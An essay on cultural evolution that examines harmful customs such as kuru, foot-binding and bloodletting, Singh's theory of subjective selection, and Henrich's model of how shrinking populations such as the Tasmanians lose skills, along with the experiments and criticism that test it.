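In most of these models, bad customs were good until conditions changed. The American anthropologist Robert Edgerton thought that many customs had never been good. In *Sick Societies* (1992), he argued that small traditional societies kept practices that made their members ill, frightened or miserable, and that colonisers were not to blame. He complained that his colleagues privately discussed the cruelty and suffering they saw in the field but left it out of their books to avoid offending the people they described.

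An outsider who calls a custom harmful may simply dislike it, so Edgerton defined maladaptation in three ways. A belief or practice is maladaptive if it causes a population or its culture to die out, if it leaves so many people so dissatisfied that their society may not survive, or if it damages people's health so badly that they can't meet their own needs. These standards are demanding, since a custom could make everyone somewhat worse off for centuries without meeting any of them.

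Edgerton's examples, according to a 1992 review of the book in Kirkus Reviews, include food taboos that led to poor diets, religious beliefs that kept people afraid, and initiation rites. His most persuasive evidence is the conversations he reports with people who felt ambivalent about their own customs or even found them repugnant. The reviewer thought the second half of the book, on the collapse of societies, suffered from circular reasoning. Edgerton's first definition does risk this, because if a society's collapse is the proof that its customs were bad, the bad customs can't also explain the collapse.

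Other anthropologists have measured some of the harm. Bruce Knauft traced the deaths of 394 adults among the Gebusi of New Guinea and found that nearly a third were homicides. Most of the victims had been suspected of causing an illness by sorcery.

People are likely to drop a harmful custom if they can see the harm, trace it to the custom, and stop without losing something they need more. Harmful customs can last when any of these conditions isn't met, or when the people harmed aren't the ones who decide whether to keep the custom.

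### Kuru

The Fore, a farming people in the New Guinea highlands, used to eat their dead relatives as part of mourning. Women and children ate most of the brain. In the first half of the twentieth century, people began to die of kuru, a disease that starts with unsteadiness and shaking and usually kills within about a year. In the late 1950s it was killing some 200 people a year, most of them women and children.

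The cause was a misfolded protein that passed from the dead to those who ate them. The illness took at least four or five years to appear, often more than ten, and in a few people more than fifty. By then a victim had attended many funerals, as had plenty of neighbours who were still healthy. The Fore blamed sorcerers, who supposedly stole a scrap of the victim's food or hair and buried it in a bundle. To stop the deaths, they held large public meetings in the early 1960s and begged the sorcerers to give up.

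Fore elders told the anthropologists Shirley Lindenbaum and Robert Glasse that they had taken up the practice from neighbours to the north within living memory. The Australian colonial government suppressed it in the 1950s, before any scientist had shown how kuru spread, and nobody born after about 1960 is known to have caught the disease.

A sceptical villager could not have found out by experiment that the practice was causing deaths. If her village had given it up and counted deaths five years later, adults would still have been dying of infections they had caught long before, and she would reasonably have concluded that giving it up did nothing. The harm is harder to detect than with cassava, where a cook who skips steps at least affects her own family.

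### Foot-binding

*Chinese Footbinding* (2022) describes how, for almost a thousand years, many Chinese women had their toes bound under the soles of their feet, which broke the bones and made walking difficult. Everyone could see this harm, and mothers who bound their daughters' feet had been through it themselves. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in 1996 that families kept binding feet because any family that stopped alone would be worse off.

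A simple game illustrates Mackie's idea. Suppose two families, each with a son and a daughter, expect to marry their children to each other. A good marriage is worth 10 to the daughter's family, and the pain and injury of binding subtract 4. A family that binds its own daughter accepts only a bound bride for its son, while a family that doesn't bind accepts any bride. The table shows one family's payoff from each choice.

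| | The other family binds | The other family doesn't bind |
|---|---|---|
| This family binds | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| This family doesn't bind | 0 | 10 |

Both families would be better off if neither bound their daughters' feet. But a family that expects the other to bind does better by binding too, with a payoff of 6 instead of 0. Both may therefore keep binding even if they know it is harmful.

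With many families, let $b$ be the share who bind. An unbound girl can marry only into the others, so her family expects $10(1-b)$, compared with 6 for binding. Leaving her feet alone is the better choice when

$$10(1-b) > 6, \qquad\text{that is, when}\quad b < 0.4.$$

A reformer therefore has to persuade more than 60% of families to stop binding. If he persuades only 10%, each of them expects a payoff of 1 instead of 6, and they will probably go back to binding. But if the same 10% promise not to bind their daughters' feet and to marry their sons only to girls with natural feet, their children can marry one another, and each family gets 10 even though everyone else still binds.

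Chinese reformers set up associations with this kind of pledge from the 1870s. Mackie cites a rural county south of Beijing where the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899, and to zero by 1919. A custom that had lasted for centuries disappeared in about a generation, as one would expect if each family was waiting for the others to stop.

Some researchers doubt that marriage was the reason for footbinding. Melissa Brown, Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates, with a colleague, studied more than 7,000 rural women and found that in most places those with bound feet were no more likely to marry into a richer family. This is evidence against the idea that mothers bound feet to help daughters marry up, but weaker evidence against Mackie's game, in which binding only keeps a girl from being turned down. Bossen and Gates think that binding kept young girls sitting still at spinning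 and other handwork, and that it ended when factory cloth made their work worthless. This would also explain when binding ended, and a fair test would compare villages that lost their handwork early with villages that took the pledge early.

### Practices that serve the people who enforce them

If Bossen and Gates are right, households profited from footbinding even though it injured their girls. The Dogon of Mali offer a clearer example of a custom that benefits some people and burdens others. Dogon women who follow the traditional religion have to spend the nights of their menstrual periods in a special hut, and they fear supernatural punishment if they don't. The anthropologist Beverly Strassmann argued that the huts let a husband and his relatives know when his wife was fertile and when she had become pregnant, so that they could judge who the father was.

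Strassmann first checked whether women could fake their visits to the huts. Hormone tests on urine samples collected over about two years showed that the visits matched the women's periods. She and her colleagues later compared the genes of 1,706 pairs of fathers and sons. Cases where the supposed father was not the biological father were rarer in families that kept the traditional religion than in Christian families, although they were rare everywhere.

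The taboo seems to work for the men. A researcher who asked only whether this unexplained ritual had a hidden benefit would find one, and might count it as a success for tradition. The women spend uncomfortable nights and lose their privacy. This harm is mild compared with kuru, but no evidence about the taboo's effects would lead the people in charge of it to give it up.

Ritual experts can gain from a custom too. Birch and Buskell describe an account of early unequal societies in which shamans allied themselves with the wealthy. The shamans claimed to reveal hidden truths that justified the social order, and received privileges in return. Their followers could not check those claims, and copying a respected person becomes dangerous in such cases.

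### Bloodletting

European doctors bled their patients for about two thousand years. They knew exactly which practice they were judging, unlike the Fore, and they could have stopped bleeding one patient at a time, unlike Chinese parents. They continued because bleeding seemed to work. Most patients recover from most illnesses, so a doctor who bled everybody saw many recoveries and had no unbled patients to compare them with.

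In the 1830s the French physician Pierre Louis published a comparison of 77 pneumonia patients who had all been bled, some earlier in the illness than others.

| When doctors first bled the patient | Patients | Deaths | Average illness among survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 4 | 41 | 18 (44%) | about 18 days |
| Days 5 to 9 | 36 | 9 (25%) | about 21 days |

The last column helps explain why doctors believed in early bleeding. Patients who survived it recovered about three days sooner, and survivors were the patients who could thank their doctors. The groups were small and Louis did not assign patients at random, so the difference in deaths could be partly due to chance. He concluded that bleeding did much less than doctors thought, but he did not tell them to abandon it.

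Helena Miton, Nicolas Claidière and Hugo Mercier found bloodletting in many unrelated societies, so Greek theories about balancing the body's fluids can't be the whole reason for the practice. The researchers think people everywhere readily accept that something bad inside a sick body has to come out.

### Subjective selection

The anthropologist Manvir Singh has built a general theory around cases like this. *Subjective selection and the evolution of complex culture* (Singh, 2022) argues that people keep the practices that seem to them to serve their goals, whether or not they do. In this form of selective retention, which he calls subjective selection, people's own judgment determines which practices last, so the process works well only where that judgment is sound.

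Hunters can see whether a spear kills deer, so spears improve. People who want rain can't see whether a ritual brings it, so rain magic improves only in how convincing it is. In Song-dynasty China, people used lizards to try to make rain because lizards look like dragons, which the Chinese had long associated with rain. A lizard would convince nobody in a society without that belief. The theory also explains why some useful practices fail to spread. Washing hands and boiling water prevent much illness, but the benefit is delayed and irregular, so it is hard to notice.

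Singh's longer statement, *Subjective selection, super-attractors, and the origins of the cultural manifold* (2025), tries to explain why unrelated societies develop such similar traditions. Shamans, specialists who enter unusual states to deal with spirits and offer services such as healing, are one example. One survey found them in more than 90% of 47 societies, and another in 29 of 33 hunter-gatherer societies. Singh argues that people everywhere want to control illness and the weather, and that they choose the healer who seems most likely to have special powers, which favors healers who seem unlike ordinary people. In field experiments on the Indonesian island of Siberut, Singh and Henrich found that people inferred supernatural power from a shaman's self-denial.

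An inherited procedure reflects earlier people's opinions about what worked. Those opinions are strong evidence about bows and bread but very weak evidence about bloodletting. Henrich's argument also requires a way for procedures to spread when nobody noticed their benefits, such as people copying healthy or successful families. Singh doubts that this copying did as much as Henrich supposes.

The theory might seem circular if it is used only to claim that a practice survives because people find it useful. Singh answers that a good explanation must name the goal and say what makes the practice convincing. Such an explanation predicts that people will drop a practice when offered something that seems to serve the same goal better. It also predicts that if an experimenter changes how effective a practice appears without changing its real effect, people will use it more or less accordingly.

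Singh's theory explains some of the four harmful customs better than others. Bloodletting is exactly what it predicts. The Fore were right that their funeral feasts let them mourn properly, but they didn't see that the feasts spread kuru. In Mackie's game, each family judges correctly, yet all of them end up worse off. Dogon women keep a custom that serves someone else's goal. Singh accepts that conflicts of interest and differences in power matter for social institutions, but his theory predicts little about the outcome.

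### The commentaries of July 2026

The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on Singh's article in July 2026. One of them, *Subjective selection needs socially transmitted goals and culturally evolving problems*, objects that people learn their goals as well as their solutions from others, and that goals accumulate and change over generations. This objection is strong for foot-binding, because no one is born wanting a daughter-in-law with tiny feet, and an explanation that begins with that wish doesn't explain the wish itself, which is the strangest part. Singh's article does allow that new technologies create new needs, as when mines flooded and miners began to want pumps. But if goals vary that freely, they explain less about why distant societies resemble each other.

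Another commentary makes the related point that social norms shape what people consider effective and which goals they feel able to pursue. A third criticizes the term as ambiguous because it can mean either the choices of individuals or a process that acts on a whole population. The distinction matters in Mackie's game, where the population does badly even though every family chooses well.

A commentary on moral progress argues that the decline of cruel punishments shows people departing from what is useful to them, and that subjective selection can explain this only in combination with empathy, reflection and institutions. Singh could perhaps reply that ending cruelty became a goal like any other, but he would then have to explain why it became one when it did.

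In his reply, Singh says the commentators mostly agreed that studying people's goals and evaluations is valuable. He acknowledges that they asked for more on power and influence, and regards many of the disputes as part of larger disagreements about how to study culture scientifically.

### Taboos as explanations of misfortune

Ze Hong, who studied divination with Henrich, theorizes that many prohibitions begin with a misfortune. Suppose a woman has a baby with a cleft lip. In many small societies people do not accept chance as an explanation for anything important, so she and her relatives go over what she did while pregnant and settle on the most likely cause, perhaps eating rabbit. Other women hear of it and avoid rabbit.

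A community that blames cleft lips on eating rabbit may forbid it. Rabbit was probably harmless, so some babies are still born with cleft lips. Since nobody eats rabbit any longer, the next family has to blame something else, such as hammering a nail, and the community now has two taboos. An ethnographer who worked in Madagascar recorded more than 600 prohibitions, covering almost every part of life.

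A village's list of taboos can't grow for ever, because people forget some of them. If the village adds one taboo every two years and forgets 2% of its taboos each year, the list levels off at 0.5 / 0.02 = 25. These numbers are only illustrative, but a village could have a stable, ancient-looking list of taboos even if every one was a mistake.

A taboo is hard to refute because people who obey it never see what would happen if they didn't. The reason for it also gets lost, because a child who notices that pregnant women avoid rabbit may copy them without learning that rabbit is supposed to cause cleft lip. Hong found what may be an example in Dabangli, a Lahu village in southwestern China. The villagers love home-brewed spirits but refuse to brew them, and used to fetch them on foot from another Lahu village two kilometres away. He interviewed more than 40 people, who usually explained that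 this was their custom. Then a 70-year-old man told him that somebody had once tried brewing and soon died of a horrible illness.

Hong could not verify the story. Old Chinese household handbooks give firmer evidence that the reasons for rules get lost over time. One from about 1568 warns that if there are puddles in front of the door, misfortune will strike the household and family members will die. Another, from about 1831, says only that there should be no puddles in front of the door.

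If the old man was right about the Lahu taboo, following Chesterton's advice to find out why the fence is there would give people grounds to start brewing, because the reason was a coincidence. Hong's process can't easily explain the Fijian pregnancy taboos, because random blame would rarely pick out the five most dangerous animals on the list. It could explain some of the items that only a few women avoid.

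### How many traditions are useful?

Cassava processing, alkali-treated maize and the Fijian taboos are famous because someone found out that they work. Anthropologists who investigate a strange custom and find no benefit have less to publish, and popular writers have no reason to write about the custom. Suppose there are 1,000 opaque practices and only 50 are useful. If 80% of the useful ones and 2% of the rest become well known, readers will hear of 40 useful practices and 19 others. About two thirds of the practices they know will be useful, although only one in twenty of all the practices is.

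Edgerton's collection has the opposite bias, because he went looking for harm. Adding cases to either list won't show how common useful traditions are, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to trust a custom she can't explain.

To estimate the share of inherited practices that are useful, researchers would have to choose which practices to study before knowing their effects. They could draw 60 of the Malagasy prohibitions at random and decide in advance what would count as a benefit and for whom. If six turned out to be useful, the true share would probably lie between 5% and 20%. That estimate is imprecise, but much better than a collection of anecdotes. Researchers should also estimate the share separately for different kinds of activity, since Singh's theory predicts that it is high among tools and low among cures. They should also measure how much harm the harmful practices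 do, because one practice that spreads a disease like kuru can do more harm than a great many good recipes do good.

Even a perfect survey of living customs would miss customs that people abandoned and societies that died out, which are the cases Edgerton's first definition of maladaptation covers. Alchian's warning about old businesses applies here too.

### The reply from cultural group selection

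Some evolutionary thinkers believe there is a general reason to expect customs to be useful, regardless of which ones are sampled. Singh quotes the biologists Heather Heying and Bret Weinstein, who say that any long-lasting cultural trait that takes a lot of resources "should be presumed to be adaptive". The scientific case for something like this comes from cultural group selection, the idea that customs spread because the groups that have them outcompete other groups. This process could favour a custom even if nobody in the group understood its benefits.

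*Cultural group selection follows Darwin's classic syllogism for the operation of selection* argues that if groups differ, if the differences are heritable, and if they affect which groups succeed, then selection will operate on groups. It adds that cultural variation between groups is massive in humans and modest or absent in other species. The argument is valid, and harmful customs don't refute it, any more than disease refutes natural selection. But it doesn't show how strong the selection is, and that strength determines how much anyone should trust a particular custom.

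In the best-known estimate, published in 1995, Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used rates of group extinction in New Guinea to calculate how long one beneficial custom would take to spread by groups replacing one another. They found it would need at least 500 to 1,000 years, though Boyd and Richerson are two of the main proponents of the idea that customs spread this way. The Fore took up eating their dead, suffered an epidemic and stopped within a century, far less time than this process would need.

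Boyd and Richerson have since modelled faster routes, in which people imitate more successful neighbours or move to join them. Singh says there is little evidence so far that migration of this kind has shaped culture much. He argues that imitation becomes subjective selection once people judge which of their neighbours' customs would serve their own aims. He also points out that group selection requires groups to differ. If belief in witchcraft appeals to people everywhere, every group will have it, and a group that lost the belief would have trouble keeping it out. One of the July commentaries proposes a compromise, in which subjective selection explains how groups get their customs and group selection acts on the result.

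Foot-binding is a difficult case for anyone who presumes that harmful old customs are adaptive. The Manchus, who did not practise it, conquered China in the seventeenth century and tried to ban it, but the Han Chinese continued it for more than 250 years. A defender of group selection can reply that foot-binding had nothing to do with the conquest and that the Manchus ruled the Han without replacing them. Both points are fair, but they also imply that a custom can injure women for centuries without affecting their group's success enough for selection to remove it.

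## How shrinking groups lose know-how: the debate since 2004

Useful customs can disappear while people still need them. In 1912 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers collected examples from the Pacific, including the loss of canoes in the Torres Islands, at the northern end of Vanuatu. The islanders' ancestors must have arrived in seaworthy canoes, but by the early twentieth century the islanders had only bamboo rafts, which were useless for fishing and too flimsy for travel beyond the island group. They still had the materials to build canoes, and it is hard to believe they had no use for good ones.

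Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argued that complex skills can decay when the number of people who learn from one another falls, even if people are as able as before and still want the skill.

### The best of many imperfect copies

Suppose everyone who learns to make fishing nets tries to copy the best net-maker. Nets are hard to make, so most learners end up less skilled than she is, but a few do better through luck or experiment. The next generation copies the best of them. A large group has so many learners that one may well surpass the old master, but in a small group probably nobody does, so the next generation starts from a lower standard.

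Let $\alpha$ be the most likely gap between the master's skill and a learner's, and let $\beta$ measure how much learners vary. Henrich assumes that their skills follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail towards high skill. Because of the tail, the average gap is a little smaller than the most likely one, at $\alpha - 0.577\beta$. In a group of $N$ learners, the best is ahead of the average by about $\beta \ln N$, where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. Average skill $\bar z$ therefore changes in each generation by the best learner's lead minus the average copying loss:

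$$\Delta\bar z = \beta\ln N - (\alpha - 0.577\beta) = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N).$$

The skill holds steady when this equals zero, which gives the smallest group that can keep it:

$$N^* = e^{\,\alpha/\beta - 0.577}.$$

Only the ratio $\alpha/\beta$ matters here, and it is high for skills that are hard to copy. The last two columns of the table give the change in average skill per generation.

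| $\alpha/\beta$ | Smallest group that keeps the skill | Change with 4,000 learners | Change with 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 230 | +2.9β | +1.5β |
| 7 | 620 | +1.9β | +0.5β |
| 8 | 1,670 | +0.9β | −0.5β |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.1β | −1.5β |

If a group shrinks from 4,000 learners to 1,000, its members go on improving a skill with a ratio of 7 but gradually lose one with a ratio of 8. The same people could therefore get better at making stone tools and worse at making nets. Henrich thinks the decline eventually stops, when people settle for something they can copy reliably, such as a plain spear instead of a barbed one.

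At a ratio of 8, only about one learner in 3,000 surpasses the master. A group of 1,670 produces such a learner in about 43% of generations, and the gains in those generations just offset the losses in the rest. Variation among learners helps, because if they all make the same mistake, nobody can correct it by copying someone else.

$N$ counts only the people who learn a particular skill from one another, so it is smaller than the population. It can be larger than one village or band if people from different groups meet often. Henrich starts from an estimated 4,000 Tasmanians when Europeans arrived. Leaving out children, and one sex for skills that only men or only women learned, reduces this to about 1,000. Leaving out older people, who rarely take up new practices, reduces it to 800, enough to keep skills with a ratio of up to about 7.3.

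### Tasmania

People walked from mainland Australia to Tasmania about 34,000 years ago. Rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, and the strait eventually became about 200 kilometres wide. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, boomerangs and many kinds of net.

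That difference alone doesn't show that Tasmanians lost anything, because mainlanders could have invented or adopted some of their tools after the separation. Bone tools are better evidence of a loss. Tasmanians were making them at least 18,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, and one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago. Over the same period, the stone tools became smaller and finer.

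Henrich suspects that Tasmanians lost warm clothing along with the bone tools, since wear marks suggest that people used some of the tools to make such clothing. Southern Australians wore possum-skin cloaks, while European visitors saw Tasmanians with wallaby skins slung over the shoulder and grease or ochre on their bare skin.

The loss of fishing is more controversial. Fish bones are common in Tasmanian sites from 8,000 to 5,000 years ago, and the archaeologist Rhys Jones estimated that fish supplied about a fifth of the meat people ate. By 3,800 years ago the bones had disappeared across the island. Europeans later reported that Tasmanians were amazed to see them catch so many fish and refused in disgust to eat any.

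One explanation is that Tasmanians forgot how to fish. Another is that they chose to stop, because seals and seabirds were better food in a cold climate. A third is that they never fished much, and the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals they had butchered. Henrich objects to the third explanation because people kept butchering seals after the fish bones disappeared. He argues against the second by pointing to the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, who lived somewhere colder and ate a lot of fish.

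Tasmanians' disgust at fish doesn't show whether their ancestors forgot how to fish or decided against it. Henrich thinks that people who never grow up eating cold, slimy animals tend to find them revolting, and after 3,800 years that would be true in either case. He also argues that his model doesn't depend on Tasmanians ever having fished, because if they never did, their failure to develop fishing is just as puzzling. But that failure would be evidence of slow improvement, not of lost know-how.

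The claim that Tasmanians forgot how to make fire is weaker still. Henrich mentions it only in a note and cites a later investigation that concluded that at least some groups could probably make fire when Europeans arrived. He calls the claim uncertain at best.

Comparisons with other peoples support Henrich's argument better than the evidence about fish does. The Fuegians had at least twice as many people as Tasmania and kept in touch with larger groups to their north. They made one kind of bone-tipped arrow in 14 steps, using seven tools and four types of wood. In a comparison of food-getting tools among 23 foraging peoples, the Tasmanians tied for last with the Tiwi, about 5,500 people living on two islands off northern Australia with little outside contact.

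The anthropologist Dwight Read published an early critique in 2006, *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, whose subtitle asks whether Tasmanian tools were simply adequate. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues re-examined the Tasmanian evidence in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They argue that bone points are the only artefact that Tasmanians definitely stopped making, and that they are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the broken end on something rough. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, waterproof shelters, bark canoes and shell necklaces, which are all harder to make. If difficult copying caused the losses, baskets should have disappeared before bone points.

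This is the best argument against Henrich's reading of Tasmania. One possible answer is that the tools were easy to make but the sewing was hard, and people had no reason to keep the tools once they stopped sewing. That fits the model but is hard to check, because skins rot. The two sides also disagree about what Tasmanians could still do. Vaesen and colleagues call their canoes seaworthy, while Henrich describes crude rafts that women towed by swimming beside them in cold water.

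### Whom learners copy

Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that people learn the way the model requires. Studies of small societies suggest that children learn most skills from their parents, not from the most skilled person around. In simulations, the link between population size and skill disappeared when people copied only their parents or only the most common practice. Copying people at random produced the link only within a certain range of population sizes.

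Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied later that year that people commonly learn from their parents first and then from someone better. Aka foragers in central Africa mostly say that their parents taught them, but young men learn to hunt elephants from great hunters. Henrich's 2004 article already covered this case. If learners copy the best person a share $p$ of the time and their parents otherwise, then

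$$\Delta\bar z = p\,\big[-\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)\big].$$

The smallest group that can keep the skill is the same as before, and skill only rises or falls more slowly.

This formula generously assumes that children who copy their parents lose no skill on average, so skill stays constant when $p$ is zero. Suppose instead that children lose as much when they copy their parents as when they copy an expert. Then only learners who copy the expert have a realistic chance of surpassing her, and their number has to reach the threshold. If one learner in ten copies the expert, a skill with a ratio of 8 needs roughly 16,700 learners instead of 1,670. If nobody does, every group loses the skill, whatever its size.

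So learning from parents can make population size irrelevant, but it doesn't protect a small group. Henrich and colleagues are probably right that most societies have some learners who seek out experts, but the size of $p$ matters more than their formula implies.

Vaesen and colleagues also object that people can respond to a loss of skill in many ways. They imagine a community whose nets catch 90 fish a day instead of 100 after a disease kills some of its members. The survivors might practise more, eat other foods or trade. They might also do nothing, since they have fewer people to feed. Henrich and colleagues answer that many tools fail completely when one part fails. Someone who forgets how to make a bowstring has no working bow and no use for her knowledge of arrows.

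### Counting tools

Island peoples are useful for testing the model because the sea limits how much they learn from outsiders. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared the fishing tools of ten Pacific island groups around the time of early European contact. They counted the tools and their working parts. According to a newspaper column by the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one unit, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever counted as 16. Groups with more people had more tools and more complicated ones. Hawaii, the most populous with 275,000 people, had several times as many tools as the smallest groups.

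Ten groups is a very small sample. Besides having more people, Hawaii has more kinds of coast than a small island, and a large society can support full-time specialists, a point Vaesen and colleagues stress. A specialist practises more than other people, so a society with specialists may have better tools even though fewer people learn each craft.

They counted eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation. Two of these, Kline and Boyd's and one on some 40 farming and herding societies, found the expected link. The other six did not, and four of them found that only environmental risk mattered. People may invest more work in elaborate tools where a failed hunt could mean starvation, whatever their numbers.

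Henrich and colleagues dispute this count. They say that several of the negative studies used the same or very similar data, and that one contained no test. They mainly object that the researchers used census figures for communities of a few hundred people, even though these communities traded with and learned from neighbours across whole regions. Bows, baskets and shell money spread widely among the peoples of western North America, and a village of 300 in such a network may draw on the skills of tens of thousands of people.

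That is a fair criticism of the six studies. But if researchers can always blame a negative result on counting the wrong population, nobody can refute the theory until someone measures who learns from whom. Studies that support the theory should have to measure this too. Kline and Boyd did at least rate each group's contact with other islands as high or low.

The two sides have a similar dispute about the Upper Palaeolithic, the period when art and more elaborate tools became common. In 2009 Adam Powell and colleagues argued that these appeared in each region once its population was dense enough. Vaesen and colleagues respond that, according to a newer genetic estimate, the change came when populations were shrinking in Africa and at a historic low in Europe. Henrich and colleagues reply that such estimates confuse population size with how much a population's groups mixed. Genetic evidence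 may therefore not be able to settle the question.

### Testing group size in the laboratory

In a 2013 experiment, Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of two, four, eight or sixteen people play a computer game in which they could make a simple tool or a complex one that earned more. Everyone first saw how to make both. Small groups were much more likely to give up the complex tool for good, and large groups improved their tools more often.

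We can learn something about Tasmania from a group of only sixteen people because, in Henrich's equation, the effect of changing a group's size depends only on the ratio between the old and new sizes. Going from two learners to sixteen adds $\beta \ln 8$ to the change in skill, exactly as much as going from 500 to 4,000. The experiment tests whether people benefit from a wider choice of whom to copy, but it doesn't measure how hard it is to learn to make real nets or cloaks.

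Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) gave learners either one teacher or five over ten laboratory generations. In an image-editing task that began with beginners, people with five teachers got steadily better, and people with one did not improve. In a knot-tying task that began with trained experts, both groups lost skill, but those with one teacher lost it faster. By the last generation of each experiment, everyone with five teachers was better than everyone with one.

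One earlier study found no effect of group size, though Henrich and colleagues suggest that its task was too easy. In 2019 Nicolas Fay and colleagues tested 543 people who made paper planes after seeing planes by one, two or four people from the previous generation. The planes flew farther over the generations only when people saw one earlier plane. Those who saw more had better planes available but didn't reliably pick them out, perhaps because they had too much to remember. A larger group therefore helps only if learners can tell whose work is best and can take it in.

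Adrian Bell measured the skills of women weavers in Tonga who were learning a new technique, and found that the skills followed the Gumbel distribution that Henrich had assumed in his model. Bell also estimated $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the same data. According to Henrich and colleagues, these estimates make it quite plausible that weavers would lose skill if their instructors were not good enough.

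### Getting a lost skill back

The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland lost several skills much faster than Henrich's equation would predict. According to his book *The Secret of Our Success*, an epidemic in the early nineteenth century killed many of the older people, who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fish spears. The survivors went without these tools for decades. Inuit migrants from Baffin Island reached them in the 1860s, and the Polar Inuit soon had kayaks again.

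In this case the teachers died before they could pass on what they knew, so a few unlucky deaths could have been enough to cause the loss. Henrich argues that chance losses like this cannot fully explain what happened in Tasmania, because chance should remove simple tools as well as complex ones, and people should reinvent some of what they lose. The Polar Inuit remained few after the migrants came, yet they kept their kayaks. Renewed contact may have helped by giving them more people to learn from. A kayak may also be easier to keep than to reinvent.

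Elsewhere, too, people have recovered skills with outside help or a surviving example. The Banks Islanders, neighbours of the Torres Islanders, also stopped making canoes, but by the middle of the nineteenth century people on the largest island had gradually begun to build crude ones again. The Tongan weavers were using a tattered old piece in a museum to try to recover a technique that had impressed Captain Cook's expedition and that Tongans later lost.

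People can work out how a cloth was woven by examining it, because it shows how the strands cross, but a loaf of cassava bread doesn't show how long the dough stood or how often the cook washed the roots. If everyone who knew the recipe died, the survivors would need to know what the steps were for, or find a neighbour who still followed them.

Suppose a community has forgotten five steps of a procedure, and there are four plausible ways to do each. If people can see whether each step worked, as when a knot holds or slips, they need at most 20 trials. If they can judge only the finished product, they may have to try as many as 1,024 combinations. And if the harm takes years to appear, as with chronic cyanide poisoning, nobody lives long enough to try more than a few.

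Knowing the reasons makes the search much shorter, just as it helps O'Madagain and Tomasello's apprentice choose a substitute for sinew. Someone who knows that a bowstring must be strong and stretch very little can test a dozen fibres in an afternoon by pulling on them, without building a bow.

Knowing what a step is for might also prevent some of the loss, because a learner may notice that she has done it badly and try again, which would reduce $\alpha$. If this lowered the ratio from 8 to 7, 620 learners could keep a skill that would otherwise need 1,670. Rediscovered skills would also be more likely to last. Henrich points out that individuals in a small group may repeatedly rediscover a lost skill, only for it to disappear because too few people copy it well.

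## Tests of whether understanding matters, 2005 to 2024

Knowing what a step is for should make a skill easier to keep, but fieldwork rarely shows how much people know or whether knowing more would help them. Experimenters can test both by adding a useless step to a procedure and seeing who copies it, or by passing a device down a chain of strangers and asking each one how it works.

In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) showed a puzzle box with a reward inside to 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 children, aged three and four, at nurseries in Scotland. A bolt covered a hole in the top of the box, and a door covered a hole in the front. The demonstrator hit the bolt with a stick, removed it, and poked the stick into the top hole. Then she opened the door and used the stick to pull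 the reward out through the front. Her actions at the top were useless because a barrier inside the box stopped the stick.

One box was opaque, which hid the barrier, and the other was transparent. Every chimpanzee and child tried both boxes, and half of them started with the opaque one. They watched three demonstrations before their first try and one more before each later try. The table gives the median share of their pokes that went into the useless hole.

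| Group | Opaque box | Transparent box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees who started with the opaque box | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees who started with the transparent box | 8% | 0% |
| Children who started with the opaque box | 71% | 80% |
| Children who started with the transparent box | 80% | 75% |

Chimpanzees copied the useless step when the box was opaque, but mostly skipped it when the box was transparent and they could see what the step did. Those that had seen inside the transparent box first rarely used the top hole of the opaque one. The children copied the step with either box, although earlier studies had found that children of about this age can predict which changes to a device will matter. Copying demonstrated steps that visibly do nothing for the result is called overimitation.

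Each group of chimpanzees had only six animals, but two further tests suggest that they understood enough to ignore the top hole. They usually chose a rake that would touch a piece of food over one that would miss it, and usually avoided food behind a clear barrier. Other primatologists object that poking sticks into holes comes naturally to chimpanzees, so the animals may have learned where to poke without copying how. Even if so, they stopped poking where they could see it was pointless. The comparison with children is weaker, because the demonstrator was human and so only the children were watching their own species.

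Anyone who can't see what a step does has a good reason to copy it. Suppose a dish is worth 20, each step takes effort worth 1, and leaving out a necessary step ruins the dish. A cook should then copy any step with more than a 5% chance of being necessary. This would justify a chimpanzee who pokes at the opaque box and a girl who copies the whole cassava recipe, but not a child who pokes at the transparent box, where the chance that poking is necessary should look close to zero.

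### Why people copy useless steps

In 2007 the psychologist Derek Lyons and his colleagues proposed that children get the causes wrong because they automatically treat whatever an adult does on purpose as necessary for the result. *Social Learning in the Real-World* also describes a milder theory, in which children copy everything at first and later drop the steps that experience shows they don't need. Such a child resembles a critical social learner, but keeps refining a procedure that already works.

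Children seem less likely to copy a step that looks like a mistake. In a 2001 study that Horner and Whiten cite, three-year-olds left out a useless action when the demonstrator followed it with "Oops". Horner and Whiten's own demonstrator repeated the useless poke three times before the children's first try, and never suggested that it was a mistake.

*Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* suggests that when a demonstrator uses one tool for both useful and useless steps, children may assume that the tool does something useful each time. It cites an experiment in which the useful step was bending a pipe cleaner into a hook and the useless one was circling a bottle with a string. Children copied less in that experiment than in studies that used a single tool. Horner and Whiten's demonstrator used the same stick for both holes.

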